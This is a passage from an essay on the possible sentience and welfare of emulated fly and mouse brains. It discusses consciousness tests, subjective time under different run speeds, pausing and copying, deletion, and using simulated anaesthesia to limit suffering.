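Some kinds of learning seem to need awareness, at least in people. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire played volunteers a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. If the tone was still playing when the puff came, people learned to blink in time whether or not they had noticed the connection. If there was a gap between the two, only those who had noticed it learned. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed that flies can also learn across such a gap, and that a distraction disrupts the learning.

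Flies can learn to link a cue to an outcome that follows after a delay, so either they have some form of awareness or they can do this without it. An emulation could help explain how they do it. Researchers could silence one type of neuron at a time until the emulated fly could no longer learn with the delay but still learned without it. This would show which circuits the harder task needs, but not whether using them feels like anything. The team should measure the response in the brain model, not the body, and train with sugar instead of shocks.

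Other researchers list features that matter according to theories of consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 for judging AI systems, including feedback loops, a workspace of limited capacity and learning from feedback in pursuit of goals. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has many feedback loops but cannot learn. Researchers can easily check an emulation against such a list because they can inspect the whole program, and the check shows exactly which features a simplified model lacks.

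A measure of consciousness is only as good as the theories behind it. Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), who include advocates of several competing theories, compare those theories in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* without settling on one. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) reports a study of 256 people that tested predictions agreed in advance by supporters of these two leading theories. The results favored neither theory, according to the Allen Institute's *Landmark experiment sheds new light on the origins of consciousness*. The back of the brain did not show the sustained connections that integrated information theory predicts, and findings from the front gave too little support to the workspace theory.

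Whether a system is judged conscious can depend on the theory used. In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) considered a dish of human neurons that had learned to play a simple video game. Of the theories they examined, only integrated information theory implied that the dish might be conscious. A planner who uses a list should therefore report the result for each theory separately, because a total score would hide this disagreement.

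Brain organoids raise the same problem as emulations, and organoid researchers are also trying to prepare tests early. On 11 November 2026, Lucia Melloni and Stanislas Dehaene published an experimental framework in *Neuron* for investigating whether organoids could be intelligent or conscious. In Weiler's *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (2026), Melloni says she does not believe today's organoids are conscious. But because the technology is developing so fast, she considers it conceivable that future organoids could be, and she wants scientists to work out now how to test for consciousness.

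The case for starting early is at least as strong for emulations, since anyone can copy a finished one overnight. Emulation teams could also check their tests more easily, because an emulation should get the same score as the brain it copies, while an organoid has no original to compare it with.

### A procedure for testing a measure

A fly team could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose a measure.** The team writes down how it will compute the measure and what result would count against it, before seeing any data from the emulation.
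2. **Test it on living flies.** The measure must separate awake flies from anaesthetised ones, with at least two anaesthetics that work in different ways. It should also give the same answer for awake flies that are moving and awake flies that are still. This is a real danger: in mice, Leslie Claar and colleagues found in 2023 that running weakened the late part of the brain's response to a pulse.
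3. **Run it on the emulation.** The team computes the signals that electrodes would have picked up from the emulated brain and analyses them with the same software it used for the living flies. The emulation's score should match theirs, both awake and under a simulated anaesthetic.
4. **Remove components.** The team takes out neuropeptides, one cell type or the ability to learn, and sees whether the score changes. Where geneticists can do the same to living flies, it checks that their scores change too.
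5. **Try models that ought to fail.** These include the same network with shuffled wiring, and one that merely generates noise with the right average activity. If they pass, the measure is too easy.

*Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* notes that conscious and unconscious brains can produce similar activity when left alone. Using a pulse is therefore better than only watching the brain's activity, because it shows how the parts affect one another.

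These tests take little simulated time. Suppose the team tests 50 altered versions of the fly in three states, from ten starting points each, and gives 200 pulses two seconds apart in every run. That makes 1,500 runs and about 167 simulated hours. If an hour of an emulated mouse carries as much risk as 800 hours of an emulated fly, as in the invented figures used earlier, the whole programme carries about as much risk as running one mouse for 12 or 13 minutes. Testing the measures on flies therefore reduces the total risk if it replaces even a short series of trials on an emulated mouse.

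The weakest part of the procedure is the assumption in step 2 that an awake fly is conscious and an anaesthetised one isn't. An analysis led by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, reported by Neuroscience News, argues that common experimental methods change both what a person experiences and how well the brain processes information, so researchers may mistake a measure of processing for a measure of consciousness. Anaesthesia also changes both. In people, reports of dreams under ketamine help to separate processing from experience, but a fly cannot describe a dream. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026) attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, wakefulness is an unreliable standard even in people.

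### Why a faithful copy must pass

A faithful copy behaves like its original whether or not it feels anything, so its behavior can't show whether it does. Measures of brain activity have the same limitation. A pulse has corresponding effects in the original and the copy, so both get the same perturbational complexity index (PCI), apart from noise. Tests of learning and lists of functional features also give the same results for both.

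An emulation will pass any test that the original animal passes, so a pass is no evidence that software can feel. Someone who agrees with Seth that only living things are conscious would have no reason to change their mind even if an emulation passed every test.

Tononi helped invent PCI, and the reasoning behind it follows his integrated information theory. A human brain emulated on a conventional computer would have a PCI as high as a waking person's, even though his theory implies that the emulation would be unconscious. According to the theory, a test of the emulation's consciousness would have to disturb the computer's transistors instead of the simulated neurons. That test would give a different answer, but only people who already accept the theory would trust it.

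Experiments on people and animals may not single out one theory of consciousness that researchers could apply to software, because two theories can agree about every living brain and still disagree about computers. Under one theory, pain might be a certain pattern of activity, and under the other, that same pattern only in living cells. No experiment on animals could show which theory is right, because all animal brains are made of living cells.

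### What the tests can settle

The tests can still change how careful a team should be, because the chance that an emulation is sentient depends on more than whether software can feel:

chance of sentience = chance that the living animal feels × chance that software can feel × chance that this model keeps what matters

The chance that a mouse emulation is sentient is the product of three chances, each assuming that the ones before it hold: that mice are sentient, that software can be sentient, and that the emulation keeps what matters for sentience. The tests bear on the third. Suppose a planner puts the first chance at 0.95 and the second at 0.5. If the emulation is crude and the third chance is 0.2, its chance of sentience is about 0.1. If it then behaves like a mouse's brain on several demanding tests, and the planner raises the third chance to 0.8, the chance of sentience rises to 0.38.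 Passing the tests is therefore a reason to protect the emulation more, even though it shows only that the copy is good. Someone who is certain that software cannot feel would put the second chance at zero, and no test result would change their estimate.

The tests are more useful for identifying models that lack the relevant dynamics. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, no neuron fires until someone stimulates the model, so it has no ongoing activity for an anaesthetic to change and no resting difference between sleep and wakefulness. If a measure depends on that difference in living flies, the model fails the test, and anyone who thinks the difference matters for consciousness has a specific reason to doubt that the model feels anything.

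*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues similarly that finding a brain-like structure in a language model would not prove experience, but failing to find one would count against it. A commenter objected that this assumes, without showing, that the structure is necessary for experience. The same objection applies here, because a low PCI is reassuring only if suffering requires complex activity in the cortex, which is not the case on midbrain accounts. Stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. Dolan's *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness* (2026) reports that two neuroscientists take this as evidence that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem. If they are right, an emulated mouse could have a low PCI and still be in pain.

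Planners should therefore relax protections only when a model fails several tests that rest on different theories and they can name the missing component that explains the failures. An unexplained failure could come from a damaged model that still suffers. Planners should also avoid using PCI scores to rank how much moral concern emulations deserve. Kreitmair argues in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* that matching degrees of moral status to degrees of consciousness is a mistake. PCI does not measure how bad an experience is, so an emulated mouse that scores 0.39 may need as much protection as one that scores 0.55.

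### From flies to mammals

Numerical results from flies will not apply directly to mammals. PCI's cutoff is based on scalp recordings from humans, and flies have no cortex. Even to adapt PCI from humans to rats, researchers had to change how they deliver the pulse and compute the score.

Flies and mammals may share some of the relevant biology. In 2019 Davide Raccuglia and colleagues found slow waves in a small group of fly neurons that grew stronger when the flies needed sleep, much as slow waves do in mammals. But in mice the response to a pulse also depends on loops between the cortex and the thalamus. Claar and colleagues found that in awake mice, neurons in both regions fell silent for about 120 milliseconds after a pulse to the deep cortex and then fired again together. This pattern disappeared under anaesthesia. A fly emulation cannot show whether a model reproduces those loops correctly.

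Practice on flies would mainly improve the method. A team would learn how to compute a measure from an emulation, how many starting states the measure requires, which measures a shuffled network can pass, and whether removing a component affects the emulation as it affects the animal. The team would still have to recalibrate every measure on living mice before using it on an emulated mouse. The rodent experiments have begun that calibration, and a mouse team could compare its emulation with their results long before it has a whole brain. Once it has joined a piece of emulated cortex to its thalamus, it can send in a pulse and look for the silence and rebound seen in those experiments.

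## Setting the speed, pauses and length of a run

Running the 1,500 fly tests described above one at a time, at the speed of a living fly, would take about a week. A hundred machines, each running ten times faster, would finish them in ten minutes. Either way, the emulated flies would be active for 167 hours in total, and if they can feel, they would experience all of those hours.

### The arithmetic of subjective time

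The total for any experiment is a simple product:

total subjective time = speed ratio × clock time × number of copies

The speed ratio is the number of simulated seconds that pass for each second of clock time. An emulation that runs for an hour at a speed ratio of 0.5 goes through 30 simulated minutes, and four copies of it go through two simulated hours in total. This total already includes the number of copies, so a planner who uses it to estimate welfare risk should not multiply by copies again.

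Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a computation twice as fast produces the same quantity and quality of experience. If so, ten simulated minutes are ten subjective minutes whether the computer takes one minute or a week to run them, and slowing down an experiment of fixed simulated length doesn't shorten it for the emulation.

Slowing does give people more time to step in. Suppose an emulation is in distress and staff take ten minutes to notice.

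| Speed ratio | Subjective time before staff notice | Clock time for a ten-minute experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 seconds | About 7 days |
| 0.1 | 60 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 1 | 600 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 6,000 seconds | 1 minute |

The emulation could suffer for 6,000 seconds only if the run lasted that long, so a short run limits the harm at any speed. At ten times real time, an experiment that simulates ten minutes would end after one clock minute, and the emulation could suffer for all 600 seconds before anyone noticed.

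Slowing also has diminishing returns, because some signs of trouble take simulated time to appear. If a sign takes p simulated seconds to become recognisable, staff then need d clock seconds to react, and the speed ratio is s, then

time in distress before a stop = p + s × d

up to the length of the run. Say a seizure-like pattern takes five simulated seconds to recognise and staff need ten minutes to react. At a hundredth of real time the emulation spends 11 seconds in distress, and at a thousandth 5.6 seconds. The slower run saves about five seconds and takes ten times as long.

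An automatic stop that reacts within a tenth of a second does better than either, even at real-time speed, because the emulation spends only 5.1 seconds in distress. But it detects only what its programmers thought to look for, so running the emulation slowly is useful mainly as a backup for harms that nobody foresaw.

### Pausing, saving and restoring

A computer pauses an emulation by keeping the model's current state in memory and no longer updating it. It saves the emulation by copying that state to a disk, and restores it by loading the copy and continuing the run.

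The state of a simple fly model is small. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) describes a single chip that simulates the 166,700 neurons of the male fly's brain and nerve cord. Each neuron needs 41 bits to record its voltage, its input and how long until it can fire again, which adds up to less than a megabyte. Spikes still travelling between neurons take up to 1.3 megabytes more. In a model that learns, the connection strengths also change, so the team would have to save them too, which would add about 58 megabytes at Ye's 18 bits per connection. The saved file should also include the state of the virtual body and of any random-number generator.

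Restoring a state does not guarantee the same run. In Ye's model, the order in which spikes reach a neuron can affect the result, so the chip delivers them in a fixed order. When Ye compressed the neurons' states into 24 bits to fit the chip, only about 42 per cent of spikes matched the original version exactly, although overall population activity hardly changed. A team that restores an emulation on different hardware may therefore get a run that is similar to the first but not identical.

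If experience depends only on the sequence of states, the emulation cannot notice a pause. Bostrom and Shulman compare a person's survival as an emulation to waking from a coma. A pause is a more complete interruption, because the brain stays active in a coma. But if staff pause an emulation in agony and resume it a year later, it will still be in agony, so they need to change something before resuming it, for example by blocking the pain signals. Restoring an earlier state prevents further suffering, but the suffering that has already happened still counts.

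In a closed loop, the team must pause the body and its surroundings along with the brain. Otherwise the body could fall over before the brain resumes. All three must also run at the same speed, because a brain running at a tenth of real time in a real-time body would see everything happen ten times too fast.

### Running in bursts and taking turns

Time-slicing means running an emulation in short bursts, or running several in turn on one machine. If ten emulations share a machine that can run one in real time, each gets an average speed ratio of 0.1. Together they go through as much subjective time as one emulation running alone on it, so taking turns does not change the total.

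Bursts are more useful for welfare because a team can require a check after each one. If staff examine the recorded activity after every simulated minute before allowing the next, and the check catches any distress, the emulation spends at most one simulated minute in distress before staff detect it. This limit holds at any speed and however long the check takes.

Digital computers already divide a run into small steps. Ye's chip updates 42 neurons at a time, so it needs nearly 4,000 rounds to move the fly's nervous system forward by a tenth of a millisecond. Anyone who thinks that a pause breaks up or destroys experience has to explain why the gaps between these rounds do not.

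### If timing or hardware matters

Experience might instead depend on physical time. It might require a fast brain process to happen within a certain number of real milliseconds, in which case a very slow emulation would feel nothing. More worryingly, pain might last as long as the physical process that produces it. Ten simulated minutes of pain, run at a thousandth of real speed, would then last about a week.

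This second view is hard to believe, because the emulation would have exactly the same thoughts and memories at either speed, and nothing it could report would reflect the extra days. The view is still a reason not to run emulations extremely slowly. A planner who gives it a 1 per cent chance of being true should expect a ten-minute experiment run at a thousandth of real time to involve about 11 times as much experience as the same experiment at real time. At a tenth of real time, the expected increase is only 9 per cent.

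Under integrated information theory, an emulation on a conventional computer has almost no consciousness, whether it is running or paused. On a chip whose parts interact as neurons do, an emulation might stay conscious even when its neurons are silent. Tononi and Koch have argued that a cortex in which almost no neurons fire could still be conscious, as long as the neurons are able to fire. To pause a run, a team using such a chip should therefore save the emulation's state and switch the chip off.

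### Does repeating a run add experience?

Replaying a saved moment is one of the riskiest things researchers can do with an emulation if each replay adds as much experience as the original, and one of the safest if replays add no experience.

In 2006 Bostrom asked whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to avoid it. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed somewhere. Bostrom finds this implausible.

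He then points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already occurs somewhere. If so, Unification implies that nobody can cause any pain or pleasure. It would also make it hard for people to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers will mismeasure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and we trust our own reading because such mistakes are rare. But under Unification each possible experience exists only once, however many brains have it, so mistaken readings would be no rarer than correct ones.

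The argument from infinity is weaker than it looks, because Duplication has a similar problem. If the universe already contains infinite pain, one more pain doesn't increase the total, although under Duplication someone can still have caused an additional pain. The case of the copied brain is more convincing because it doesn't depend on cosmology.

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is more sympathetic to the view that repeating a life is worth less than creating a new one. He imagines that researchers can emulate the whole life of a dying woman, Alice, many times, or emulate many different people once each. All the lives are good, and none affects anything outside its computer. Kent describes two intuitions: "replication futility", that the repeats add no value, and the weaker "replication inferiority", that they add less than new lives would. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that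 a billion identical Alices would be less worth creating than a billion different people. He also sees little reason to distinguish between copies that run at the same time and copies that run one after another.

Kent finds some support in the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that splitting into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it doubles the years lived. But Parfit was mainly asking what splitting is worth to the person who splits, and answering that doesn't settle whether a second copy's pain counts.

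Kent's intuition also seems to depend on the lives being good. Variety is a reason to prefer different good lives to identical ones, but not to mind the hundredth identical torture less than the first. One version of replication futility does apply to pain: the claim that identical runs produce a single set of experiences. This is Bostrom's Unification and faces the same objections.

Kent adds that small differences between copies should hardly matter. If a second identical run adds nothing, a second run with one slightly different shade of red adds almost nothing. So someone who discounts repeats can count thousands of fly variants at full value only if the variants differ in what they feel, not just in their parameters.

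Duplication has the better arguments, at least for suffering, and partial doubt about it doesn't make mass repetition safe. If it has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and repeats add nothing if it is false, 100 identical runs carry as much expected suffering as 50.5 separate ones.

### What counts as another run

Bostrom also asks when one computer becomes two. He imagines splitting its every wire and component lengthwise, then sliding insulation between the halves. Before the insulation goes in, current blocked in one half could cross to the other. Afterwards, each half would respond to its own inputs whatever happened to the other, and he concludes that this independence creates a second mind. By this test, two emulations that take turns on one machine are separate minds, because changing the input to one doesn't affect the other.

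The test is also useful for deciding how to protect a run against hardware faults. Running the whole emulation on two independent machines and comparing the results would double the experience. Duplicating each small component and merging the outputs at every step would not double it, because neither set of components ever runs the program independently.

The same reasoning suggests that playing back a recording adds no experience. A recording shows the states in order, but one state doesn't produce the next, and changing an early state would have no effect on later ones. Teams should therefore record enough the first time to avoid running the emulation again. This may not take much storage. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues simulated 15 minutes of activity in a patch of mammalian cortex with about 77,000 neurons in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed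 On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). The simulation produced some 223 million spikes. At eight bytes per spike, a full list would take less than two gigabytes.

### Is deletion a harm?

Deleting a paused emulation causes no pain. If deletion is a harm, it is probably because the emulation loses good experiences it would otherwise have had. But an emulation that stays paused forever misses those experiences too, so deletion matters only if someone might have run it again in good conditions.

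Which file the team deletes also matters a lot. If it keeps the starting state and deletes the state at the end of a ten-minute run, the emulated mouse loses only its memory of those ten minutes. People often lose a similar amount of memory under light sedation, and we don't usually think of that as a death.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later, and the idea suits emulations too. Storing a fly's state costs practically nothing. A mouse's state takes up one or two terabytes, which is still affordable if the team keeps one state per animal instead of one per run. Saving the state would also let someone repair a damaged emulation later without running it in the meantime.

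The main risk of storing an emulation's state is theft, because a stolen mouse emulation would be as easy to copy as the male fly's wiring. Teams should encrypt stored states and keep them offline. A team that cannot secure them should delete them, because losing a possible future benefit is better than letting strangers run unlimited copies of an animal that may be able to suffer.

### How fast current models run

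Some models already run faster than the brains they imitate. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved Shiu and colleagues' fly model from ordinary software to 12 of Intel's brain-inspired chips. In the test that stimulates sugar-sensing neurons, it ran 82 times faster than before. The largest detailed model of a mouse's cortex, which runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has almost ten million neurons, according to UEC (2025), the Tokyo university that helped lead the project. GeekWire reports that each simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute.

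| Model | Hardware | Speed ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, sugar test | Ordinary processor | 0.23 | Wang and colleagues |
| Fly brain, sugar test | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 19 | Wang and colleagues |
| Fly brain, every neuron firing 40 times a second | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 0.17 | Wang and colleagues |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | One programmable chip | 1.15 | Ye |
| Patch of mammalian cortex | Four AI processors | 22.7 | Schöfmann and colleagues |
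| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | Fugaku | At least 0.03 | GeekWire |

Engineers often report the inverse of the speed ratio, clock time divided by simulated time, and call it the real-time factor. A real-time factor of 0.05 means the emulation runs 20 times faster than real time, and a planner who misreads it as a speed ratio will underestimate subjective time 400-fold.

On the Loihi chips, the fly model slows down more than a hundredfold when its neurons become very active. Multiplying clock time by an advertised speed can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of simulated time, so teams should record simulated time directly. A sudden slowdown on such hardware could also serve as a simple alarm, since it may mean that the emulation is having something like a seizure.

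Modellers have good reason to want more speed, because learning can take hours or days of simulated time. Schöfmann and colleagues report that researchers aspire to run simulations 100 times faster than real time. At that speed, a ten-minute delay in noticing distress would amount to almost 17 subjective hours. But adding processors doesn't always increase speed. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four processors to eight, their best speed ratio fell to 15.6. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware limits on mammalian simulations, ahead of raw processing power.

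Hardware no longer forces simple fly models to run slowly, but mammal models will take longer to reach that point. Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends*, expected a cell-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034 and a human one probably after 2044. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have already simulated a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on a Chinese supercomputer, but they do not give a speed ratio. They saved memory by regenerating random connections whenever they needed them, which would not work for the wiring of a particular brain.

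A detailed mouse emulation will therefore probably run slower than real time at first, perhaps into the mid-2030s, though simplified versions could exceed real time earlier. Emulations may not stay this slow. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post, estimates that a human emulation could run at up to about five times real time on 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. Teams should set a speed limit in the software from the start, because slow hardware limits the speed only until someone buys faster computers.

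### Practical defaults

Researchers should set the length of each run in simulated seconds, based on what they need to measure, and program the emulation to stop at that point. A new emulation could first run for one simulated second, and each later burst could be twice as long as the last, provided staff have examined the recording and found nothing wrong. Nine bursts would total 511 simulated seconds, and the longest would last 256.

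Software should check the brain model's activity many times per simulated second and automatically pause the run if it detects runaway firing, seizure-like rhythms or strong activity in pain circuits. The alarms can be very sensitive, because the emulation can resume exactly where it paused and a false alarm wastes only staff time. Engineers can test the alarms beforehand by putting deliberate faults into an artificial network that resembles no animal's brain.

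A tenth of real time is a sensible speed for first runs. At that speed, staff who react to a problem within a minute can stop the run within six subjective seconds. An experiment lasting ten subjective minutes still takes under two hours, a small delay in a project that needs years of scanning. Running faster than real time should wait until the automatic stops have proved reliable.

Teams should run one copy by default. If they need to compare many variants, they can screen them in very short runs and continue only those that behave like the animal.

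Researchers should log the subjective time of every run, with repeats and anaesthetised runs in separate columns. Suppose that in one week a team does a ten-minute run, restores a saved state 20 times for 30 seconds each, and runs three copies for five minutes each, all in simulated time. The log should show 600 + 600 + 900 = 2,100 seconds, or 35 minutes. A weekly limit on that total would stop the team from avoiding the single-run limit by splitting a long experiment into many short ones.

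## Testing an emulation under simulated anaesthesia

Short runs and automatic stops limit how long an emulation can suffer. A team could also try to prevent suffering altogether by running early tests with the emulated brain in a state like general anaesthesia or dreamless sleep. If the sedation works, an emulated mouse won't feel the effects of a copying error that would cause it agony if it were awake.

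Sedating a model takes almost no computing power, because it means changing a few parameters. Anaesthesia is probably a safer state to copy than sleep, because a sleeping brain may be dreaming and can wake itself.

### What anaesthetics do to a brain

The injected anaesthetic propofol acts mainly on GABA-A receptors. When GABA binds to one of these receptors, a channel opens and lets chloride ions into the neuron, which makes the neuron less likely to fire. Propofol keeps the channel open for longer. Ketamine and xenon instead block NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate, so excitatory signals end sooner.

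Isoflurane and other inhaled anaesthetics have no single obvious target. *The volatile anesthetic isoflurane causes global suppression of neuronal activity* (Chang, Mazuera and colleagues, 2026) lists evidence that these drugs strengthen GABA-A and glycine receptors, weaken NMDA and nicotinic acetylcholine receptors, disrupt neurotransmitter release and alter potassium channels. A team simulating isoflurane would have to guess how much each effect matters, so propofol is easier to simulate.

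Deep anaesthesia replaces the irregular activity of wakefulness across the cortex with slow waves, below 4 hertz, in which neurons fire together and then fall silent together. Deep sleep produces similar waves through a different mechanism. Acetylcholine levels drop, which increases adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to become harder to excite after it fires.

### Sedating a model

Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, copied these effects in a model of the human cortex. When a spike arrives at one of their model's synapses, the synapse's conductance jumps by an amount Q and then fades:

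G(t) = Q e^(−t/τ)

Added up over time, the effect of one spike is Qτ, so changing τ changes how much each spike does. The team used these settings:

| State | Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Inhibitory τ from 5 to 7 milliseconds | 40% more inhibition per spike |
| Ketamine or xenon | Excitatory τ from 5 to 3.75 milliseconds | 25% less excitation per spike |
| Deep sleep | Adaptation from 5 to 120 picoamps per spike | Neurons tire much faster |

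The first model was a network of 10,000 neurons. With waking settings, it could either stay silent or, after a brief stimulus, keep firing on its own. Longer inhibition or stronger adaptation made this self-sustained firing unstable. Slow waves appear near the point where it becomes unstable. This happens because adaptation builds up while the neurons fire until the firing collapses, then wears off during the silence until firing can start again.

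The team then derived equations for the average activity of such a network and used them to model each of 68 brain regions, connected according to brain scans. All three altered states produced slow waves across the model. A pulse to one frontal region spread widely in the waking model but reached only a few regions in the altered states. Under simulated propofol and sleep, the regions' activity also matched the connections between them more closely than in the waking model, as it does in people.

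These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the receptor changes alone are enough, because Sacha and colleagues also raised adaptation from 5 to 30 picoamps for both kinds of drug in the whole-brain runs. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) warns that the match between drugs and parameters in such models is "generally non-unique", so different settings can produce the same slow waves. *A class of mean-field models to bridge molecular to brain scales* (Destexhe, 2026) calls for models in which each region has its own firing properties.

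The ketamine result is more worrying. Blocking the model's NMDA receptors to simulate ketamine made its response to a pulse much simpler, which is usually a sign of unconsciousness. But the volunteers described earlier gave complex responses and dreamed under ketamine, so the model looks unconscious in a condition in which living people dream. Sacha and colleagues compare the model with human pulse data for propofol, midazolam and xenon, but not for ketamine.

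An emulation models individual neurons instead of regional averages, so a team would change the settings of every synapse that has the relevant receptor. They would have to rebuild Shiu and colleagues' fly model first, because it combines excitation and inhibition in a single input that fades at one rate, and they couldn't prolong the inhibition alone.

Programmers must also get the direction of each change right. Destexhe describes a model of psilocybin in which reducing a potassium current that leaks out of neurons made brain activity stronger and more complex. Inhaled anaesthetics are thought to increase such currents, so a sign error could stimulate an emulation that the team meant to sedate.

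### Anaesthetised worms and flies

A sedated emulation has to be compared with a sedated animal, and the most detailed comparison is with the worm. Chang and colleagues imaged neurons in the heads of 15 worms, first awake and then in 2 and 4 per cent isoflurane. About half of worms stop reacting to a sharp touch at 3 per cent. The team measured each neuron's activity by how much its calcium signal varied.

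At 4 per cent isoflurane, activity fell by 55 per cent in neurons that release acetylcholine, 40 per cent in those that release GABA and 31 per cent in those that release glutamate. Dopamine neurons, which were quiet to begin with, hardly changed. Across all types, the drop was roughly proportional to how active the neuron was when the worm was awake, so the busy hub neurons that control crawling lost the most. An emulated worm under simulated isoflurane should reproduce this pattern neuron by neuron, a much stricter test than slowing down overall.

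Simulated sleep would not produce the same pattern as simulated anaesthesia. *Anesthesia isn't sleep* (Chang, Mazuera and colleagues, 2025) compared the two states in worms. During sleep-like rest, two neurons, RIS and ALA, become strongly active while most others go quiet, and ALA inhibits AVE, one of the hub neurons for crawling. If the anaesthetic isoflurane worked through the same circuit, the activity of ALA and AVE should have become more negatively correlated as the dose rose. Instead, the correlation went from −0.29 in awake worms to +0.23 at 8 per cent isoflurane.

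*Isoflurane Impairs Low-Frequency Feedback but Leaves High-Frequency Feedforward Connectivity Intact* (Cohen, van Swinderen and Tsuchiya, 2018) analysed recordings from 13 flies with electrodes reaching from the eye to the centre of the brain. It measured how well signals in one place predicted later signals in another. A dose of isoflurane that stopped the flies reacting to puffs of air weakened the slow feedback signals from the centre towards the eye, but left the faster inward signals intact. If consciousness depends on feedback, as recurrent processing theory holds, a team would hope to see this kind of change in a sedated emulation.

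A team emulating a mouse brain will need recordings from mice. *CaNetiCs* (2025) applied the same method of analysis to worms and mice under isoflurane and found different dynamics in the two species.

### What a team can test before waking the emulation

| Property | Can a team test it under sedation? |
|---|---|
| Wiring | Yes, without running the model at all |
| Stability | Partly, because sedation can hide runaway activity |
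| Firing rates | Yes, against animals at a matching dose |
| Responses to a pulse, light or touch | Yes, against animals at a matching dose |
| Stored memory | Only as the strength of synapses the team already knows about |
| Learning | No |
| Behaviour | No |

An emulation under simulated anaesthesia has to be compared with an anaesthetised animal, because anaesthesia changes how circuits respond as well as how strongly. A study listed in *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) found that isoflurane makes neurons in a mouse's primary visual cortex less selective for the direction of movement. If an emulated cortex stayed as selective as a waking mouse's, it would be either inaccurate or not properly sedated. For flies, *Local Versus Global Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Visual Processing* (Cohen, Zalucki and colleagues, 2016) provides recordings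 of visual responses across the brain under isoflurane.

Sedation can hide the faults that matter most when the emulation wakes. In the simple loop between cortex and thalamus described earlier, activity settles at I / (1 − ab), where I is the input and ab is the strength of the loop. Suppose ab is 0.9 in a healthy mouse and 1.02 in a faulty copy, and that anaesthesia weakens the loop by a fifth. The sedated mouse settles at about 3.6 times the input and the sedated copy at about 5.4 times. Both look stable, so a team that checks only for stability will miss the fault, but the copy's activity will grow without limit once it wakes. The team can detect the fault under sedation by comparing the copy's firing rates with those of a sedated mouse, which will show that the copy is about 50 per cent too active.

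The emulation has to be awake for tests of anything a sedated animal can't do, such as checking whether a fly still approaches an odour it learned to associate with sugar, or any closed-loop test of behaviour. Before waking it, the team should have matched the emulation to living animals at several doses. The team can then lower the simulated dose in small steps, run the emulation for a few simulated seconds at each, and stop if its activity differs from the animals' activity at the same dose.

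The team should wake the emulation from a state saved before the tests, because a sedated emulation with working plasticity might retain traces of what was done to it. *General Anesthesia* notes that patients under anaesthesia may likewise form implicit memories, which influence them even though they can't recall anything.

### Patients who respond under anaesthesia

Even in people, anaesthesia does not always work as intended. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses them, so they could not move even if awake. In the isolated forearm technique, an anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of that forearm, so a patient who is awake can still squeeze a hand when asked.

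In 2017 Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues tested 260 adults shortly after doctors had inserted a breathing tube (*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*). Twelve responded to the command, and five of those squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. A later study tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40. Eleven per cent responded, about half of those signalled pain, and nobody remembered the commands (University of Sydney, *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation*, 2022).

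These patients may not have been awake in the ordinary sense. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (2025) points out that patients in forearm studies respond to commands but do not move on their own to alert staff. But a patient who can report pain when asked is not in the state an emulation team would want. The forearm technique also misses anyone who is dreaming and doesn't hear the command, so the true rate of experience under anaesthesia could be higher.

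Some of these failures would not carry over to software, because a simulated drug stays at the level the programmer sets. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously before the breathing tube was inserted were less likely to respond, which suggests that the first dose was wearing off in some of the others.

The brain monitors' performance is more relevant, because an emulated mouse can't squeeze a hand on request. Sanders and colleagues recorded scores from depth-of-anaesthesia monitors, on which a higher number means lighter anaesthesia. Before the tube went in, patients who responded averaged 54 and the others 42, with standard deviations of 20 and 14. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would have missed almost four in ten responders.

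### Sedation depends on the model

Propofol given to a patient acts on a real brain. In an emulation, the drug and the brain are both reconstructions, and the team is using sedation precisely because it does not yet trust the reconstruction. This is the main weakness of the proposal. If failed sedation leaves the emulation as able to suffer as it would be awake, then

welfare risk when sedated = welfare risk when awake × chance that the sedation fails

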